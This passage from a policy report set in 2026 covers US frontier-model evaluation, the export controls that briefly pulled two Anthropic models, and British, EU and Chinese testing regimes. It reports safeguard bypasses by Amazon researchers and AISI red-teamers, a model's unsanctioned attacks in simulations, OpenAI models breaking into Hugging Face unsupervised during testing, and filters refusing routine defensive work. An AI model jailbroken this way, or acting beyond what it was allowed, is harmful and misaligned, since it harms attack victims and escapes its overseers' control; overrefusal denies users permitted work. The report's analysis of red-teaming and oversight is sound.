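The order does not classify the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) notes that the order doesn't require publication either, so the White House could choose whether to release it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules to regulate the most important tech in the world" (quoted in Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a wider shift in which decisions about who may use a model move out of open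 politics. The AI Now Institute has a different complaint, that the leaked contents do not seem to address many of the core concerns about AI safety.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Cyber tests go wrong often enough for this to matter. Outsiders know about the cheating and the set-up error in AISI's tests only because AISI disclosed them. If the NSA's benchmark had a similar flaw, a dangerous model might score below the threshold, and few people would be able to notice.

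The Federation of American Scientists proposes that research centres that already do classified work for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations. This would provide an outside check without publishing the tests, and federal agencies would still make the final decision. These centres don't depend on AI developers for money. The extra step would take time, which is scarce in a 30-day review, but the centres already have secure buildings and technical staff.

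The federation also wants NIST to publish the criteria for trusted partners. The case for keeping these criteria secret is weak, because they contain no information about how to attack a computer, and the choice of partners affects both safety and competition.

Fortune (2026) reports that smaller and open-source developers fear the framework will entrench closed models, and that only a handful of firms were present when officials discussed it. Excluding open models spares their developers the review, but may also leave them without the government contacts and early partners that larger rivals gain.

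### An intelligence agency or a civilian tester

The NSA employs many of the government's best cyber experts. It knows which techniques foreign hackers use and which systems most need protection, and much of that knowledge is too secret to share with a civilian agency. It can also test a model against realistic targets that CAISI might not be allowed to know about.

But the NSA breaks into foreign computers as well as defending American ones, and its director also leads US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force. A model that finds unknown flaws is dangerous to the public but useful to the agency. If testers discovered a flaw with such a model, the agency might prefer to keep it for spying rather than have it patched. That conflict long predates AI, but early access to every leading model would make it larger. In August the agency's deputy director said the NSA wanted access to "all"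 AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

OpenAI and others in the industry argued that a civilian agency should do the evaluations and pressed the administration to keep CAISI's role. CAISI already has agreements with developers and experience in biology, and it has published some of its results. But the June order gives NIST, CAISI's parent agency, only a consultative role. Companies may also prefer CAISI because it has no power to stop them.

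CAISI and the NSA could share the testing, and the NSA's AI Security Center reportedly already works with CAISI on evaluations. CAISI could run the general tests, including those for biology, and publish what it safely can, while the NSA handled questions that need classified knowledge. The federation's main criticism would still apply to the cyber threshold, because the same official would set the standard and decide which models meet it.

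### Staff and money

Not all the agencies given new work in June were ready for it. CISA had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which reportedly led much of the order's drafting, has only a few dozen people, and some of its AI specialists had recently left. The Treasury had little experience of AI policy before Mythos Preview. Horizon, which reports these figures, has an interest in drawing attention to the shortage because it runs a fellowship that places technical experts in government, but the losses at CISA are large enough to be a concern anyway.

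The staff shortage matters most in defence. A few skilled testers with enough computing power can evaluate a model, but helping thousands of hospitals and water companies use one to defend themselves takes many more people. Finding a dangerous ability quickly is much less useful if the government cannot then help the likely victims prepare.

The administration is responding by recruiting more experts. The order expands the cybersecurity track of Tech Force, a programme that brings technologists into government for limited terms, and NSPM-11 creates a reserve of vetted outside AI experts for agencies to call on. Both could help within months, but temporary staff take their experience with them when they leave. The order also provides no new money, and the Congressional Research Service lists funding and technical responsibilities among the matters the order leaves unclear.

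### Voluntary in name or in fact

Developers can legally ignore the framework, but the law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised them to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days. It added that the framework could become the basis for more substantial federal oversight.

Critics such as Conner say the framework is already a "de facto" licensing system. The Next Web argues that its secret thresholds and government preview create a gate that companies can't publicly challenge. A person familiar with the discussions told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

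Events in the summer of 2026 partly support the critics. In June, before the framework existed, the government used export controls to temporarily take two Anthropic models off the market. Forlini reports that the government then worked closely with OpenAI before the launch of GPT-5.6 in July, and that Google gave it early access to a cyber model the same month. Other companies had just seen a competitor's models taken off the market, so they had a strong reason to cooperate regardless of what the order provided.

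This pressure works on large American companies that want federal contracts and fear other federal powers, but it has little effect on foreign developers. Axios' source said of the framework, "China doesn't care about that." The Congressional Research Service identifies further gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

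A compulsory system would make companies' duties clearer and let them challenge decisions in court. It could also slow releases and put small developers at a disadvantage. Proposals before Congress include a bill that would require evaluations of certain models before deployment and a draft that covers security testing of frontier models. Until Congress acts, a company's freedom to refuse testing depends more on how officials use their other powers than on the June order.

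## The June 2026 export controls on two Anthropic models

Ten days after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which made testing of frontier models voluntary, the Commerce Department used export law to force two Anthropic models off the market. The government had never before enforced export law to control access to an AI model, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). The controls lasted 18 days, and officials explained little of their reasoning in public.

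### From release to recall

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its filters blocked many cybersecurity requests, including some harmless ones. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few organisations in Project Glasswing could use it. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government and AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

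At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that immediately required it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report on the letter, adds that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says the company had about 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality that fast, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

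Two weeks of daily talks followed. On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and government agencies, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported. Foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic could also use it. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June.

| Period | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
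|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | The public | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26–30 June | No customers | Approved US organisations, as Anthropic reconnected them |
| From 1 July | The public, worldwide | Approved US organisations, with talks continuing about other partners |

The 26 June permission did not mention Fable 5, so for four days foreign engineers at Anthropic could legally use the version with fewer safeguards but not Fable 5 itself.

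### The disputed bypass

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so it had no obvious reason to want the model withdrawn. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how the vulnerability could be exploited.

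The two sides disagree about how serious this was. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the bypass could produce a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes a senior official who blamed the controls on the company's response to the warning.

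Anthropic replied that when it repeated the work, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration code. Nobody had found a "universal" bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

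Anthropic's reply is strong if its tests are right, because withdrawing one model does little for safety when an attacker can get the same help from several others. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a lot to lose from the order. The tests also covered only what Amazon's researchers had obtained, and officials may have worried that a more skilled attacker could take the technique further.

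Concerns about China might explain why Lutnick also restricted Mythos 5. Semafor reports that US officials objected to Anthropic sharing Mythos with partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. The bypass doesn't explain the restriction, because Mythos 5 users already had fewer safeguards to get past.

Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already bad. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after Anthropic objected to the use of its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls, which strengthened suspicions that the administration was punishing the company. But Anthropic wasn't the only developer under pressure. At the government's request, OpenAI limited its 26 June release of GPT-5.6 to a short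 list of partners.

### How a letter can require a licence

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the detailed rules. Normally a company checks a public list to find out whether it needs a licence to send its product to a given country.

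BIS can bypass the list by sending an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that certain transactions now require a licence. The requirement applies at once, without public consultation. BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the letters don't need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. S&P Global (2026) reports that the departments conducted no such review in this case.

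The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick relied on. The first is a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second covers items that military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia, might obtain. The second ground fits the order poorly because, although Mythos 5 might well interest Chinese military intelligence, the order also required a licence for a Japanese bank or a Canadian law student.

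### Whether using a model is an export

If a company in California shows controlled source code to a Canadian engineer on a temporary work visa, US law treats this as an export to Canada, even though the code hasn't crossed a border. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". The rule applies only if there is a "release" of the technology itself, and it doesn't apply to permanent residents of the United States.

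Giving a foreign employee access to a model's weights probably counts as a release, but people who use a hosted model never receive the weights. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access. The bill would have been largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

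The government's best reply is that a rival might eventually get much of what the weights contain through distillation. US agencies have accused Moonshot AI of distilling Fable 5.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the argument would succeed, because the rules already deal with a similar case. Programmers write source code that people can read, then convert it into object code that computers run. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from the object code, yet the deemed-export rule covers only source code. BIS has also said that potential access to a technology doesn't amount to releasing it. Distillation may be easier than reconstructing source code, but most users never attempt it, and the order covered all users.

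Rozenshtein also suggests treating some of the answers as controlled technology. Export rules define technology as information needed to develop or use other controlled items, and working attack code might qualify. Every answer reaches the user, so there would be no dispute about release. But this argument would support controls on dangerous answers, whereas Lutnick restricted the whole model without saying which controlled items it could help someone develop.

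The legal case for the order was therefore strongest for Anthropic's foreign engineers who handle the weights, and weakest for ordinary users. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a federal judge to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, so an injunction would have had little left to stop.

BIS has since taken a different approach to remote access. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November, companies need a licence to export advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese firms. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also removes model weights from the public control list. The Biden administration had added them in January 2025, and the Trump administration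 announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the listing. The rule applies to chip exports, so it doesn't settle whether using a hosted model is an export.

### The case for acting fast

Export controls can stop access to a hosted model within hours, which neither the voluntary framework nor an act of Congress can do. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* calls a sweeping suspension the conservative choice if officials believe a bypass could give foreigners dangerous cyber abilities. In that case, officials stop access first and study the technical details afterwards.

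A temporary suspension can make sense even when the danger is unlikely. Suppose, with invented figures, that officials estimate a 1 percent chance that a bypass will lead to $10 billion of damage in the week they need to investigate it. The expected harm is $100 million, so a week's suspension is worthwhile if it prevents the damage and costs less than that. The argument weakens if attackers can switch to another model, or if the suspension continues after officials have had time to investigate.

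### What the shutdown cost

Allied governments and companies lost a tool for finding flaws in their own systems. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes their cyber capabilities as "stunted by the loss". The first permission to resume covered only US institutions. Anthropic's older models were still available, which must have reduced the harm to organisations that could switch quickly.

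A nationality test was also a crude way to reduce the risk of cyberattacks. An American criminal could misuse a bypass as easily as a foreign one, while a foreign engineer at Anthropic might be best placed to fix it. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that such a ban shuts most engineers at leading US laboratories out of their own models, because up to 70 percent of technical staff are foreign-born. They overstate the effect, since many foreign-born staff are citizens or permanent residents, whom the order didn't cover. Even so, a company would have to sort its staff by immigration status. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the episode to say that it may collect data on users' citizenship and nationality.

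Some of the harm to defenders continued after the controls ended. To satisfy the government, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* notes that security professionals had already complained about Fable 5 refusing routine defensive work.

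The shutdown may also have pushed users towards Chinese open-weight models, which Washington cannot switch off. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and promoted it as available without borders. The Japanese company Sakana advertised a model free of "the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser say the timing was no coincidence. That may be true of the marketing, but Z.ai must have started training GLM-5.2 before the shutdown.

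They also report that Chinese open-weight models accounted for under 2 percent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service for switching between models, in late 2024 and roughly 61 percent of use among its top models in 2026. Most of that rise must have come before June, and OpenRouter's customers are unusually ready to change models, so the figures don't measure how many users left because of the shutdown. There is better evidence of a political effect. A Congressional Research Service report, as summarised by MeriTalk, found that the withdrawal had renewed other countries' efforts to rely less on American AI.

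### An assessment that outsiders could not check

Lutnick did not tell Anthropic what the specific danger was. On 18 June, four House members from both parties sent him twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office. They asked who had evaluated the models, whether other models had the same ability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted.

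In July, Kessler said the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks". When a congresswoman asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, but he did not make clear whether CAISI had tested the bypass before Lutnick sent the letter. The only public account of CAISI's results comes from Anthropic, which says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought that of the old safeguards too, it is harder to see why the order was necessary.

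The way the controls ended raises a similar doubt. A filter against one technique addresses the concern that attackers would use it, but does little about the broader concern that they would find others, as Anthropic expects them to. So either officials had been worried mainly about a narrow flaw, in which case a worldwide shutdown was a heavy response, or the other terms of the settlement mattered more than the filter. In those other terms, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases, and report malicious activity. The detailed terms are not public.

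Keeping the details of a working bypass secret was reasonable, since publishing them would have helped attackers, but that doesn't justify withholding the standard that officials applied. Anthropic is drafting such a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. They propose to score a bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first two. The companies have an interest in lenient scores, so the government would need to set the thresholds or check the results.

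Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a fair and transparent process. Rozenshtein argues that Congress must set the standards if the government is to control whether models are available. For now, the decision depends on the judgement of the commerce secretary. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its promises, but he set no criteria and offered no appeal. Kessler told the House committee that other developers now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they stay out of the voluntary framework.

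## How Britain, the European Union, China and international bodies assess the risk

Before Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) helped test its safeguards. AISI has no regulatory power, so it could not have stopped the release. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, obliges developers to test their most powerful models, and officials can fine those that don't. China also requires tests, but they mainly cover what chatbots tell the public.

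### AISI's remit and access

The institute was called the AI Safety Institute when Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced it in November 2023 at an international summit on AI safety. The government renamed it in early 2025 and gave it a broader mandate that includes AI-enabled cyber threats, according to an OECD policy summary. It is part of the science ministry, whereas the NSA, which leads the American cyber tests, is an intelligence agency.

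AISI has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts the 2026 budget of AISI's American counterpart, CAISI, at about $10 million, roughly a ninth as much.

Developers give AISI their models voluntarily. According to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, AISI has reached agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for access before release. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos Preview for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

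AISI tests AI models' safeguards as well as their abilities. When The New York Times visited in May, four AISI experts were trying to get a chatbot to explain how to produce anthrax. The chatbot refused until they used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and then it gave detailed instructions. The same team took about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest model. AISI has found major gaps in the safeguards of every leading model it has tested, and reports them to the developers to fix. These results show that skilled people can get past the safeguards, but they don't measure how much the answers would help a novice.

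It is less clear how much AISI learns about how models are made. It describes its access to companies' "development approaches" as privileged, but The New York Times reports that its researchers are not told how the top models are trained. Both could be true if companies discuss their safety methods but not the details of training. Without those details, AISI can measure how well a model hacks but not whether the developer deliberately trained it to, so it cannot tell policymakers whether leaving out that training would make the next model safer.

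### What AISI publishes

AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it with selected agencies and companies. It publishes much more about hacking than about biology. Between January and late October 2026, its blog carried at least eight posts on models' cyber abilities and two on biology, both from 26 October. According to one, removing dangerous data before training an open-weight protein model works as a safeguard, but further training may undo it. The other is about whether coding agents can rebuild a restricted biological tool from a published description.

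AISI may publish less about biology because the details are riskier to disclose, not because it does less work on the subject. Reporting that a model finished 22 steps of a simulated attack reveals little that an attacker could use, whereas a detailed account of which laboratory problems a model can solve might guide someone to the right questions. But the secrecy leaves outsiders with much less evidence about biology, where evidence was already thinner.

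AISI also has a reason to be tactful, because it relies on developers' invitations and a company that disliked a report could legally refuse it access next time. It has still published results that developers can't have welcomed. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models did.

### The National Cyber Security Centre's forecasts

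The NCSC has published forecasts specific enough to check since 2024. Its probability terms follow a fixed scale used by British intelligence analysts, in which "unlikely" means about a 25 to 35 percent chance, "likely" 55 to 75 percent and "almost certain" at least 95 percent. The first two forecasts in the table come from *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (2024) and the third from *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (2025). The last comes from a speech by the NCSC's chief executive, reported in RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*.

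| Forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|
| AI will almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks by 2026 | Probably right, but nobody has a count of attacks with and without AI |
| Advanced uses of AI are unlikely before 2025 | Right, as far as anyone knows; Anthropic detected the first espionage campaign run largely by AI in September 2025 |
| Fully automated, advanced attacks are unlikely before 2027 | Overtaken in July 2026, though by models under test |
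| By 2028, attackers will likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale across critical infrastructure | Still open |

The NCSC's third forecast, that skilled people would stay involved in advanced attacks, held up for only about a year. They were still involved in the 2025 espionage campaign, but nobody was directing OpenAI's models when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The forecast was about what the technology could do without a skilled operator, and the break-in is better evidence of that than most deliberate attacks, in which people were still giving orders. It was an accident during testing, though, and arguably not an attack in the NCSC's sense.

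The miss suggests that the forecasters underestimated the pace, as AISI did when it estimated how quickly models' hacking abilities were doubling. A single miss doesn't discredit them, though, because events given a 30 percent chance should happen about three times in ten.

The 2028 forecast looks cautious about what attackers will be able to do. Known flaws are the easiest to exploit, and RAND's researchers already think that AI agents let unskilled people attack many unpatched systems. Whether attackers will choose to do so is less certain. The NCSC's chief executive attributes three-quarters of cyberattacks on British infrastructure to hostile states, and a state may prefer to save its access to a power grid for a crisis.

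### MI5's warning on biological weapons

On 13 October 2026 Sir Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic security service, MI5, warned about AI and biological weapons in his annual speech. He was concerned that AI could "change the stakes" on existing weapons or help create new ones. Constantin (2026), in *MI5 opens an AI threat centre*, reports that McCallum worries about this misuse most and said it had not yet happened.

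He was more definite about other uses. AFP's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI was "already supercharging" the contest between cyber attackers and defenders. He also said MI5 had caught terrorists trying to use it to improve their reconnaissance and attack methods. The speech therefore contains evidence that people with violent aims use AI, but not that they have used it for biology. Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5’s Warning on a ‘New Era’ of Security Threats* describes a public example, also unrelated to biology, in which supporters of Islamic State made a video with an AI-generated newsreader after the 2024 attack on a Russian concert hall.

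MI5 may know more than McCallum, its head, can say in public, and it is an intelligence agency's job to worry before something happens. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London, whom Constantin quotes, thinks well-resourced groups and states are the more immediate concern because AI amplifies existing expertise. She thinks know-how, materials, equipment and delivery remain large barriers. Her view fits the laboratory trials, which found no large benefit for novices, better than a warning about amateurs would. McCallum's words cover both amateurs and well-resourced attackers.

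He also announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre inside MI5, with experts from AISI, the NCSC and the National Crime Agency. Its task is to "separate the bluster from the realities" and give the government one agreed assessment. Combining their expertise should help, because estimating risk requires AISI's knowledge of what models can do and MI5's knowledge of who might want to misuse them. But a single assessment can hide disagreements between departments that would expose a weak assumption. The centre has no announced power over developers, so a company could still release a model that the centre considered dangerous.

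### What the EU requires

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. For a language model, the usual approximation is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training data

Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which puts it above the Act's threshold, though a model with half as many parameters would fall below it. As training methods improve, models below the threshold can match the capabilities of older ones above it, so the Act also lets the European Commission designate smaller models.

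A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Developers of open-weight models above the threshold have the same duties.

The Act gives little detail on how to do the tests. That is in the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts drafted with input from companies and others. Its safety chapter lists four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber abilities; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The Code therefore gives biology and hacking equal standing, unlike the American order of June 2026.

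For each risk, the developer first works out how harm could occur and sets the level of risk it would consider unacceptable. It then tests the model, trying as hard to bring out dangerous abilities as a realistic attacker would. Outside evaluators must usually take part, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find anyone qualified. The developer compares the results with its limit, allows a margin for error, and goes ahead only if the remaining risk is acceptable. It sends the Commission's AI Office a report on the model, normally before release.

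This procedure resembles the capability thresholds that Anthropic and OpenAI adopted voluntarily, and it has the same weakness, which is that the company chooses the limit. The AI Office can question a lax limit, but the Code sets no common threshold for how much help with a biological weapon is too much.

The Code also sets deadlines for first reports of serious incidents, counted from when the developer learns of its model's involvement.

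| Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Such a deadline might have helped in July, when OpenAI acknowledged its models' part in the Hugging Face breach five days after Hugging Face disclosed it. It's uncertain whether the deadline would have applied, though, because the Act is mainly concerned with models on the EU market and OpenAI was still testing some of the models involved.

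### What the EU can enforce

The duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a developer to reduce a serious risk. If necessary, it can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

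Developers have until August 2027 to make models they put on the market before August 2025 comply with the Act, although newer models have since overtaken most of these. The Code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

These duties largely don't apply to biological design tools. Under the Commission's guidelines from July 2025, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can produce language, or images or video from text. A model that produces genomes would not usually qualify, however dangerous its output. The EU's proposed law on DNA screening would catch some misuse of these tools when someone orders DNA.

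The Act has also given Europe no special access to the strongest models. When AISI received Mythos Preview in April, no EU body did, and the Commission's powers had not yet taken effect. Since August, a developer that sells in the EU has had to answer the Commission's questions. A developer can avoid this obligation by not selling there, but that would also deprive European defenders of the model.

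### China's frameworks and tests

China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025), which standards bodies produced under the direction of the internet regulator, also warns that AI could give extremists knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and make cyberattacks easier to automate. It recommends safeguards but does not bind developers.

China's compulsory rules focus more on content. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities if the service could influence public opinion. Under a 2024 technical standard, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a company needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, most of which concern content such as political subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy. It also needs at least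 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of them.

A chatbot could pass the test and still be very good at breaking into networks, because the test measures what it says, not what it can do with tools. The rules cover services offered to the public in China, so they do little about weights that foreigners download. Z.ai's two-week delay before publishing GLM-5.3's weights was the company's own decision.

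### The proposed Chinese export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the ministry named preventing misuse as one aim and said most AI technology would stay freely exportable. Rivalry with the United States is another likely motive.

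The exemptions are wide. The draft would cover deploying a restricted model abroad, but people in other countries could still use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. By contrast, the American order against Anthropic in June treated a foreigner's use of a hosted model as an export. Technology already public through papers or open-source releases is also exempt, so the controls would not affect the weights of GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro.

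New open-source exports would go through simplified licensing. If that includes the weights of future frontier models, Chinese officials could examine a model before anyone could download it, an opportunity the American framework doesn't provide for open weights. They might not check for hacking or biological abilities, since an export office may care more about keeping valuable technology in China. The list is still a draft, but exporters already have to register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

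### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, is the closest thing governments have to a shared assessment. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and AISI provides the secretariat. The report reviews existing research and does not include its own tests of models.

On cyber risk, the report found that criminals and state-linked groups were actively using general-purpose AI, and that it was uncertain whether attackers or defenders would gain more. It cited a competition in which AI found 77 percent of the vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted in real software. It also said that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack. That was a fair summary in February, but Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated attack in April, and the Hugging Face breach followed in July.

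The report's main evidence on biology was that several developers had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make a biological weapon. The report distinguishes this from finding that the models do provide such help, which would be stronger evidence of danger. It gives less attention to whether such help would lead to a working weapon, which remains the hardest question to study.

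The report expresses confidence in ordinary words and lists the gaps in the evidence for each risk. It has no fixed scale like the ones the NCSC and the UN's climate panel use. A scale would make it easier to see that the evidence on cyberattacks, which includes real victims, is much stronger than the evidence on biology. It could also imply false precision where only a handful of small trials exist. The report calls the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments may choose the wrong measures if they act early, or act too late if they wait for proof.

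Other international bodies have even less to do with testing. The Biological Weapons Convention bans countries from making or keeping biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A UN working group on strengthening it is due to meet in Geneva from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks*. A network of government AI institutes, which met in Seoul in July, works on common testing methods that could let one country rely on another's results, although no member has to adopt the methods.

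### The systems compared

| | Who tests | Compulsory? | What the public sees | Biology and cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | AISI | No | Selected results | Both in the remit, with far more published on cyber |
| European Union | Developers and outside evaluators; the Commission can also test | Yes, above the threshold | Developers' summaries, where needed to manage the risk | Equal in the Code |
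| China | Developers, with checks by the authorities | Yes, for public services, mainly on content | Lists of registered services | Both in guidance, neither central to the compulsory tests |
| United States | CAISI and the NSA | No | Some CAISI results; the NSA's benchmark is classified | CAISI covers both, the June order only cyber |

Britain has the most impressive public record of testing but the least power to act on the results. The EU has more power and a thinner testing record, and the Commission's powers are too new to judge how it will use them. The two could complement each other because the AI Act lets the Commission appoint outside experts, and common methods would make it easier for the Commission to accept evidence AISI had already gathered. The Commission would still have to persuade AISI and the developers to share results they now keep private.

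The rules treat cyber and biological risks equally, but the evidence on them is likely to differ in quality. Hacking tests are far quicker than laboratory trials, so a developer that has to report on both risks before a release will tend to send the AI Office strong evidence on cyber risk but only written test results on biological risk. Officials could reduce the gap by paying for regular laboratory trials and sharing the results with every developer.
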